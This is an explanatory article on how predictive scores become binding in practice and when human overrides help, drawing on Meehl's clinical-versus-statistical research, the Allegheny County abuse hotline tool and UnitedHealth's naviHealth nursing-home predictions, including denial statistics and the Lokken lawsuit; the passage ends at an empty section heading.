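# Algorithmic predictions as binding benchmarks and the use of human overrides

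## Scores, cut-offs and overrides

A predictive score is a number that a statistical or AI model computes for one case to estimate an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, whether a defendant will miss a court date, or how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home. Insurers, lenders, courts, police forces, hospitals and welfare agencies use these scores. Scoring is older than computers; in the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess built a score for the Illinois parole board by counting the points in each prisoner's favour.

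Organisations usually introduce a score as advice to a professional, who still makes the decision. But managers may then measure staff against the score, or ask them to justify every departure from it, until it is easier to follow the score than to override it. Whether this is a problem depends largely on how often professionals are right when they go against the score, which psychologists have argued about since at least the 1950s.

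### From a phone call to a recommendation

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker takes the report and decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending someone to investigate the family. The county holds hundreds of pieces of administrative data on the adults and children involved, far more than anyone can weigh systematically for each call. So in August 2016 it gave its workers a model that condenses the data into one number. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe the steps in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

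The developers trained two models on the county's past referrals. One estimates the probability that the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other estimates the probability that somebody will report the child again. Both use demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, welfare benefits, criminal justice records and behavioural health records. The tool then ranks the probabilities and converts each to a whole number from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of the ranking. The worker sees only the highest number that any child on the call received from either model.

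Suppose a neighbour reports a family with two children. The older child gets 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and the younger gets 18 and 14. The worker sees the highest of the four scores, 18.

The 18 is only a ranking until the county's chosen cut-off turns it into a recommendation. When any child's removal score reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". If the younger child's 18 had come from the other model, the worker would have seen the same number without the label. A cut-off also discards information. Families scoring 17 and 18 may have almost the same estimated risk but fall under different rules, while families scoring 18 and 20 fall under the same rule.

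If the worker screens the call out anyway, that decision is an override. The worker may have private information, meaning facts about the case that are available to the professional but not to the model. For example, the caller may have mentioned that the children moved in with their grandmother last week. The override rate is the share of scored cases in which the human decision differs from the recommendation.

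### Advisory, presumptive and binding use

A score is advisory when the professional sees it and may depart from it without giving a reason, getting permission or facing a penalty. It is presumptive when it determines the outcome unless someone gives a reason or gets approval. It is binding when it determines the outcome and the person handling the case cannot change the result.

The hotline's use of the score is advisory below the cut-off and presumptive above it. Despite the word "mandatory", the use above the cut-off is not binding, because the worker can still screen the call out if a supervisor approves. It would be binding if the software opened an investigation at a score of 18 and nobody taking the call could stop it.

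Official labels are a poor guide to how an algorithm is used. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) observe that institutions may praise an algorithm's advice while cautioning that it should not determine the decision. Such a caution establishes who is formally responsible for the decision, but not how hard it is for that person to depart from the advice.

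Requiring a written reason discourages overrides the least. Even so, a worker who must type a reason to override a prediction, but not to accept it, will accept some doubtful ones when busy. Requiring approval discourages overrides more, because the worker has to tell a supervisor, perhaps repeatedly, that they know better than the model. When employees have a target for following the model, each override counts against their own record. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that manages nursing-home care, managers gave staff a target for keeping stays close to the length an algorithm predicted.

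Workers also risk more blame for overriding a score than for following it. If the worker follows an 18 and the investigator finds nothing, the county has wasted a visit and upset a family. If she screens the call out and the child comes to harm, the file records the 18 and her decision to ignore it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, relay a related idea from research on automation, that a decision aid acts as a "moral buffer" because people feel less responsible for the outcome when the machine seems to be in charge. A worker who overrides the score loses that protection.

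With enough of these burdens on overriding, an officially advisory score becomes presumptive in practice, and sometimes nearly binding. Discouraging overrides may still be good for the people whose cases the staff handle, if the score predicts better than the staff do.

### The case for letting the rule decide

The best-known argument for binding use comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl compared how well professionals and formulas predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur when both have the same facts about a person. "Clinical" here covers any judgement that a specialist in any profession forms in the head. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria are. According to the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did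 about as well as the professionals or better in all but one.

Burgess's parole study, the earliest, took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of offence, age and previous record, and added up one point for each favourable fact. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In Meehl's account, two prison psychiatrists who also assessed the men were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success on parole, against 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also leave out cases they considered doubtful, which the tally could not. Recht, who puts the cut-off at ten points, gives the tally 86% for success and 51% for failure.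 The two accounts probably differ because they use different cut-offs, but in both, a tally that a clerk could do by hand predicted about as well as trained psychiatrists.

A comparison from the University of Minnesota is more striking because the humans had much more information. Theodore Sarbin compared five counsellors' predictions of the first-term grades of 162 freshmen with those of an equation. The equation used two numbers, the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of those, several other test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, a preliminary interviewer's notes and their own interview with the student. For the men, the counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 and the equation's at 0.45. For the women, the figures were 0.69 and 0.70.

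In 1954 Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis. Later work covered a much wider range of predictions. William Grove and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, a pooled statistical review, of 136 studies. They published it in full in 2000, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises it. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the humans were clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant a gap of roughly 60% right against 50%. The humans had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Years of experience and training made little or no difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where human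 judgement does better, but the eight studies that favoured humans had nothing obvious in common.

Recht summarises a second meta-analysis, published in 2006 by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. The statistical method did better in 52% of its 48 predictions, the humans did better in 10%, and the two performed comparably in 38%. Ties arguably count in the formula's favour too, since a formula is usually cheaper to run.

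Why do such crude formulas do so well? Consistency is part of it. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas professionals disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, and *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction*, a chapter in an online textbook of psychological assessment, points out that an unreliable judgement cannot be a very accurate one. Consistency also has a value apart from accuracy. Two families with the same record get the same score whoever happens to be on shift, and treating like cases alike is something most people want from a public agency. (They are alike only in what the county has recorded, of course.)

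The other part is combining the facts. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of case files rated particular features of an interview. A rough formula that combined their ratings predicted how cases would develop, with a correlation of 0.52 on new cases. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, so the readers could identify the relevant features but could not combine them into a valid prediction.

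Recht thinks the result is true almost by definition. Suppose all cases are sorted into groups that look identical in the data, and q is the share of a group in which the outcome happens. A forecaster who sees only those data has to treat everyone in the group alike, so the prediction that is most accurate on average is "yes" if q is above one half and "no" if it is below. The natural estimate of q is the rate in past cases, which a statistical formula supplies. If predictions are judged by their average success, the statistical method is therefore more or less certain to win.

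The argument depends on three conditions, though. The outcomes must be few, the data must be machine-readable, and the future must resemble the past. Recht warns that the last condition often fails because populations change faster than people update the formulas. Medical risk assessments, for example, can stay the same for decades though they lose their value within years. Staff who defer to a formula for long enough may also lose the expertise they would need to notice that it no longer works. A person awaiting a decision cares more about that decision than about how well the formula does on average. Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed to do away with them.

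### Broken legs

The argument also requires that the human and the formula have the same data. Researchers still use Meehl's example of what happens when they do not. A formula puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 0.90, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, so any sensible person would override the formula.

A better statistician could not have prevented the problem, because broken legs are rare and, in Meehl's account, none of the 750 cases behind the formula included one. The override is safe because the fact is certain and its bearing on the outcome is obvious, since a broken leg immobilises a person and going to the cinema takes some mobility. At the hotline, hearing that the children now live elsewhere is fairly close to a broken leg, but a feeling that the mother sounded evasive is not.

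Meehl still expected people to see too many exceptions to a statistical table's predictions. In his 1954 book, he imagined a clinician who insists that "this one is different", or that he is surer than usual this time. Meehl replied that one can count how often the clinician was right on such occasions and ignore him if his record is worse than the table's. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that professionals who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

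*Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction* gives several possible reasons for this. Professionals see an unrepresentative sample of people, they neglect base rates (how common the outcome is in general), and they seldom learn how their predictions turned out. It may also matter that every case has something unusual about it, so anyone looking for an exception will find one.

Melton, whose study Meehl reviewed, tested something close to an override. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 freshmen, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to predict less accurately than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. But the weaker counsellors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus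 Statistical Prediction*.

### When an override helps

For a yes-or-no decision the dispute comes down to short arithmetic. Suppose staff override a share r of all cases, and a share p of those overrides is correct. With only two possible answers, an override is correct exactly when the model was wrong. In the cases they override, then, the staff are right a share p of the time, and the model would have been right a share 1 − p of the time. Accuracy over all cases changes by

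r × p − r × (1 − p) = r(2p − 1).

If a model is right 80% of the time and staff override it in 10% of cases, then out of 1,000 cases the model gets 800 right and staff change 100 answers. If they pick those 100 at random, the model was right in about 80 of them. Staff make those 80 answers wrong and correct the other 20, which leaves 740 right answers, or 74%. In the formula, p is 0.2 and the change is 0.1 × (0.4 − 1) = −0.06. Other values of p give the following results.

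| Share of overrides that are correct (p) | Mistakes repaired | New mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (random choice) | 20 | 80 | 74% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 60 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 84% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

Overrides raise accuracy only if p is above 0.5. In the row for 0.4, staff are twice as good as chance at finding the model's mistakes, but their overrides still make the decisions worse. Evidence that people in real workplaces override wrong scores more often than right ones therefore doesn't by itself show that their overrides help.

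The test is harder to pass when the model is more accurate. If the model is right 80% of the time, staff have to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than 2.5 times as often as usual. If it is right 95% of the time, they have to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than ten times as often as usual.

All this treats one mistake as equal to another, and at a hotline they are not equal. Let M be the cost of missing a child in danger and F the cost of a needless investigation. A worker who screens in a call that the model would have left alone saves M with probability p and wastes F with probability 1 − p. That is worth doing on average if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

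p > F / (F + M).

When a worker screens out a call that the model would have flagged for investigation, F and M swap places and the condition becomes p > M / (F + M). If a missed child is four times as bad as a needless visit, an override that adds an investigation needs to be right more than 20% of the time, while one that cancels an investigation needs to be right more than 80% of the time.

Whether workers should add investigations without further information depends on how the cut-off was chosen. The county may already have weighed the two errors in the same way, in which case the tool recommends an investigation whenever the risk is above 20%. Calls below the cut-off then have a risk under 20%, so a worker who adds investigations without knowing more than the model will be right less than 20% of the time. To justify an override, she needs a broken leg, a relevant fact the model lacks.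 If the organisation chose its cut-off for some other reason, such as the number of investigators it can pay, overrides that guard against the worse error can help even when staff know no more than the model does.

The same arithmetic suggests how a penalty for overriding affects accuracy. If a worker can judge fairly well how likely she is to be right, a small penalty makes her drop the doubtful overrides and keep the strong ones. The override rate falls, p rises, and accuracy may well improve. A large penalty stops the strong overrides too. If she can't judge this, the penalty reduces good and bad overrides alike, which helps if p was below one half and does harm if it was above.

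Green and Chen tested how well people judge when to rely on a model. They asked laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial and about loan applicants, with a model's risk estimate to help them. They trained the model for defendants on 47,141 real people whom courts had released, using five facts: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any previous failure to appear in court. Almost every way of presenting the estimate made participants more accurate than they were without it. But under all conditions, participants could not judge how accurate they or the model were, and they did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed. Green and Chen say that judges or loan officers may behave differently from these laypeople.

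Field studies of American judges, and of managers who overrule hiring tests, come closer to measuring p in practice. Measuring p is hard because the decision often makes the outcome impossible to observe. When a judge detains a defendant who would have been released based on the score, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have come back to court.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

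Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The concept comes largely from aviation and health care. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, which researchers call omission errors. They also followed its recommendations when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it, which researchers call commission errors. A hotline worker would make an omission error by passing over an alarming call because the score was 4, and a commission error by sending an investigator because the score was 19, although the caller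 had plainly named the wrong family.

The effect does not appear in every study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. Unlike the cockpit test, these experiments compared two kinds of adviser, so they would not reveal whether people relied too heavily on both. In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in checking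 childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more cautious.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: rejecting a model's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people made forecasts such as how well MBA students would do, based on admissions data. Some participants saw a statistical model make mistakes before they chose whether to rely on it or on human forecasts. They were less likely than the others to choose the model, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster.

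De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task affects whether to expect automation bias or algorithm aversion. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the right answer at the time. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts of what people or markets will do, where any predictor, human or machine, will be wrong fairly often and users see the errors. Complex tasks and time pressure also make people rely on a system too much, while giving them some control over its output makes them less inclined to reject it.

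The override rate alone does not show whether staff follow the model blindly or override it out of stubbornness. Two hotlines with the same 80%-accurate model and the same override rate of 10% can end up at 74% and 84% accuracy, depending on which calls the workers override. A very low rate, such as 2%, may mean that the model is seldom wrong, that staff have stopped thinking, or that their manager counts overrides. A high rate, such as 40%, may come from aversion to the model or from a bad model.

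Workers may also override a score because their job involves more than prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a call worker also has to consider the county's resources, what the caller said, and whether anyone has investigated the family recently, and that the county does not expect workers to follow the score every time. A worker can accept the risk estimate and still screen out a call with a score of 18 because an investigator visited the family a few days earlier.

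## Nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth's naviHealth

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member and the insurer pays for the care. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy), as long as the patient needs that care. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same care, but they save money on each day a member doesn't use. The average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* by KFF, a health policy research group.

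Nursing homes have the opposite incentive. For decades they made good profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed Medicare for unnecessary care, according to Ross and Herman's (2023) investigation for the health news site STAT. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, founded naviHealth to cut this waste by managing patients' care on behalf of insurers after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in May 2020. naviHealth also works for Humana and many regional insurers.

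### How a prediction leads to a denial

naviHealth's algorithm is called nH Predict. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation and answers a series of questions, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software compares the patient with about 6 million earlier patients. Within minutes it returns an expected length of stay, a target discharge date, and estimates of the therapy and help the patient will need. The expected number of days is the score, and the day on which they run out can serve as a cut-off.

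The score reflects how long similar patients stayed, not necessarily how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of a stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so some of those stays probably ended because an insurer stopped paying. The company has not published a study of how accurate the predictions are.

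Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August after surgery. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August.

In naviHealth's process, a case manager follows the patient, collects records from the nursing home and decides whether to support more days. If the case manager doesn't support them, the case goes to one of naviHealth's physician reviewers, called medical directors. Only they can deny coverage. A few days after the predicted date, at four o'clock on a Friday, Millam's family received notice that payment had ended. Millam still could not put weight on her leg. Staff were moving her with a hoist, and she needed round-the-clock help with dressing, eating and other basic tasks.

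Millam's family kept her in the nursing home and appealed. They lost the first two appeals. Livanta, a Medicare contractor that reviews such disputes, rejected the second, finding no medical reason for daily skilled nursing. Millam went home in late October with a bill of almost $40,000. On 25 November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and owed the full cost.

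Ross and Herman don't report how the medical director in Millam's case treated the prediction, but they do report how one treated it in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer was another naviHealth client, and her stay was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. The algorithm had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a judge called its decision "at best, speculative".

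Judges do not always side with the patient. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes Judith Sullivan, 76, who could walk only a few feet with help when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing-home stay. She lost two appeals and then a hearing before a judge, although the insurer sent nobody to it. The 18 extra days she stayed cost her $10,406.

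### From an estimate to a staff target

Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they did not object to the algorithm itself, which they found useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. They complained that after UnitedHealth took over, managers began to push back when staff tried to extend care past the predicted date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

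naviHealth then made the algorithm's predictions part of case managers' performance reviews. In 2022 it told case managers to keep the combined length of their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. Former case managers said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

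Amber Lynch, a naviHealth case manager, lost her job in the spring of 2023. By her account, she had missed the length-of-stay target and also paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was only part of the reason. Another case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week. A caseload that large leaves little time to argue for an extension. Lynch and her colleagues said that naviHealth refused most of the extensions they requested.

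Some of the refusals concerned the kind of fact for which an override is safest, close to Meehl's broken leg. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that naviHealth had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service, so needing more of it bears directly on whether a patient qualifies. A supervisor told the staff that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read every document.

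naviHealth also gave case managers arguments to use on nursing homes. If a nurse said that a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document told the case manager to reply that the projections came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients around the country, and to ask: "Why would this patient be any different?"

Meehl, who thought clinicians claimed too many exceptions, might have asked the same thing. The question is fair if a good answer changes the result. A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But a case manager who accepted that evidence would add days to her total, so the target gave her a reason to find it unconvincing.

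### What a 1% margin allows

If the algorithm projects a total of 100 days for ten patients, the case manager meets the target only if they use no more than 101. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs five extra days, the other nine have to use four fewer days combined than predicted. Some may well recover early, but if they don't, the case manager has to miss her target or press for someone to leave.

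Chance alone would make many case managers miss the target. Consider a hypothetical caseload of 27 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days. Suppose the predictions are correct on average, actual needs vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days (an assumption, since naviHealth has published no such figure), and one patient's recovery doesn't affect another's.

The predicted total is 27 × 17 = 459 days, and 1% of that is about 4.6 days. Early and late recoveries partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √27, or about 41.6 days. The 1% margin is thus 4.6 / 41.6 = 0.11 standard deviations. If the total is normally distributed, it exceeds the prediction by more than 1% about 46% of the time.

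Luck matters less when there are more patients. If the case manager refills those 27 places every 17 days, she handles about 580 patients a year. Under the same assumptions, the chances of exceeding each margin are as follows.

| Patients counted together | Chance of exceeding 1% | Chance of exceeding 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (one caseload) | 46% | 37% |
| 580 (about a year's patients) | 30% | 6% |
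| 6,000 | 5% | below 0.1% |

Across a whole company, a 1% overrun means that either the predictions are too short or the stays are too long, but for one case manager it is mostly noise. To be 95% sure of meeting the 1% target on a single caseload, she would have to discharge patients about 2.4 days earlier than predicted, on average.

In 2023 the total also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. Including them presumably made the target easier to meet, but it also meant a case manager's figures could improve when a patient got worse and left.

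Even an unbiased prediction is a poor end date for an individual patient's care. If patients are about as likely to recover later than predicted as earlier, roughly half will still need care on the predicted end date. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that the neediest patients would suffer most, because an end date based on averages comes too early for them.

### UnitedHealth's reply

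UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. In statements to Ross and Herman, naviHealth called it a guide that helps inform providers, families and other caregivers about the help a patient may need in the nursing home and after returning home. UnitedHealth said that medical directors make all adverse decisions and base them on Medicare's coverage criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. It rejected as false the claim that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so.

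A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons when a case manager missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or use it in isolation to judge an employee. The former case managers said that supervisors watched their length-of-stay numbers closely. Ross and Herman obtained one case manager's written goals for 2023, which included the 1% target, and a presentation that tracked case managers against it month by month.

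The company's fullest account is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing. According to the filing, case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve further coverage but may not deny it. A case manager who cannot tell whether care is still medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually, without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 case managers handle stays in progress, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. UnitedHealth also offered documents to show that directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

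The filing also says the prediction is meant to give staff time to arrange home care, order safety equipment or find somewhere else for the patient to live. It says case managers also use the prediction to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs skilled care, but they remain responsible for the schedule.

Even if all of this is true, the target could still affect who loses coverage. A case manager who approves more days keeps the case away from the medical director, but the extra days count against her. If she refers the case instead, a physician may end the stay. The target therefore influences her choice before the physician decides, and the prediction helps determine when she makes that choice. The score is officially advisory, but for a case manager with a 1% target, it looks much closer to presumptive. It was never strictly binding, since staff could still get some patients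 more time. naviHealth has not published an override rate, so it is unknown how often they did.

### Denial rates and reversal rates

No public study compares nH Predict's dates with the dates when patients stopped needing skilled care. Most of the available figures concern the earlier decision of whether the insurer will pay for a patient to enter a nursing home.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for post-acute care, meaning care in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals after a hospital stay. The insurer denied 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing homes alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. UnitedHealthcare's denial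 rate across all types of care barely changed.

The timing suggests that nH Predict caused the rise, but the figures can't show that it did. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions. The insurer was also testing a separate automated model, and reviewers who used it denied more requests, which internal minutes attributed to evidence that the original reviews had missed. According to Ross and Herman, until November 2023 naviHealth's internal rules sent some requests straight to its physicians, including most of those from people who already lived in nursing homes. Staff said that the physicians usually denied these requests, so such rules could raise the denial rate without any algorithm.

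Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing homes rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Much of that increase came at least five years after Humana began using naviHealth, which further complicates the link between naviHealth and denials.

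The Inspector General of the US health department has since looked at 19 insurers, which cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing-home admission in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% for requests that insurers reviewed themselves and 9% for other contractors. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of all denials. The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, and 97% of those naviHealth had issued.

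A companion report found that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term hospitals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. If so, naviHealth denies many requests without the algorithm, and a high denial rate is weak evidence of the algorithm's influence. AHIP, the insurers' association, objected that the Inspector General had ignored the uneven cost and quality of post-acute care, as well as administrative reasons for denials, such as missing documents.

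The best-known figure in the dispute, a 90% error rate for nH Predict, comes from the complaint in the lawsuit *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. The complaint bases this figure on its claim that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. That rate covers only appealed denials, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong.

At the Inspector General's rates, patients appeal 180 of every 1,000 denials of nursing-home admission, and the insurers reverse 171 of them. Nobody reviews the other 820, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 820 were correct, to about 99%, if none were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the share lower than the 95% reversal rate. But some people with strong cases are too ill or too tired to appeal, or don't know that they can. For all types of care in 2024,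 patients appealed only 11.5% of denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

A denial may be reversed on appeal because the appeal included documents that were missing before, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. A wrong denial is also different from a wrong prediction, because nH Predict estimates a number of days, while a denial is a judgement that the patient does not meet Medicare's criteria. Measuring the algorithm's error would require comparing its estimates with how long patients needed care.

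Appeals against the end of coverage come closer to the decision that nH Predict might influence. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes a review by Acentra, the contractor that hears these appeals in 29 states. Acentra found that 92% of the Medicare Advantage patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when their insurer announced that it would stop paying. Many patients won an appeal and then received another notice during the same stay, and one patient received 12 notices in all. In the repeat appeals, Acentra disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. Lipschutz works for a group that represents patients, but the figures come from Acentra. They cover many insurers, and they too include only people who appealed.

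Repeat denial notices make an appeal less useful as a check on the predicted date. A former naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. naviHealth replied that it can issue a second denial when an obstacle to the patient's leaving, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been resolved, or when it disagrees with the contractor.

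Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever, and the next morning he did not recognise his wife. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. His case can't establish that a different discharge date would have changed the outcome.

Shorter stays are not always worse for patients. People generally want to go home, and patients can catch infections in a nursing home. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. But most such comparisons use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and set the targets.

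In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked for some of the missing figures: how many notices the insurer issues to end nursing-home coverage, how long patients have stayed when they receive one, and how often patients win their appeals. To test the algorithm itself, researchers would also need the predicted date for each patient.

### Individual assessment and the Lokken case

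American courts objected to standard limits on nursing-home care long before nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. The government could not let the companies that processed Medicare claims deny coverage under blanket rules that had no basis in law. Toby Edelman, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that an algorithm built into performance goals would violate that ruling. naviHealth says its physicians assess each patient individually.

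Medicare made a similar requirement explicit in a rule that took effect in January 2024. Insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm or software that leaves those circumstances out. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. KFF Health News reported that UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already consistent with the rule.

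Under the same rule, an insurer's approval for a course of treatment must last as long as the treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, Medicare's guidance has also required an insurer that lost an earlier appeal to state what has changed in the patient's condition before it ends coverage again. Lipschutz doubts that insurers take this seriously enough, because they send so many repeat notices.

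These rules govern the grounds for a denial. They have less grip on a staff target, because a physician can assess a patient individually after the target has already discouraged the case manager from approving more days. (European and some US state laws have their own requirements for human involvement, which a later section covers.)

The *Lokken* case may show how much the target mattered. Patients and their families filed it as a proposed class action in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company used nH Predict in their place.

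UnitedHealth then argued that case managers' performance metrics were irrelevant as evidence because case managers cannot deny coverage. The court disagreed in March 2026. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how case managers and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The company must also produce documents about the purpose and design of nH Predict and about its internal oversight of the tool.

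The court refused the plaintiffs' request for the algorithm's source code, data and rules. The case may therefore reveal much about how the target affected staff but little about how accurate the predictions were. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

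### Discharge predictions as a prompt for discussion

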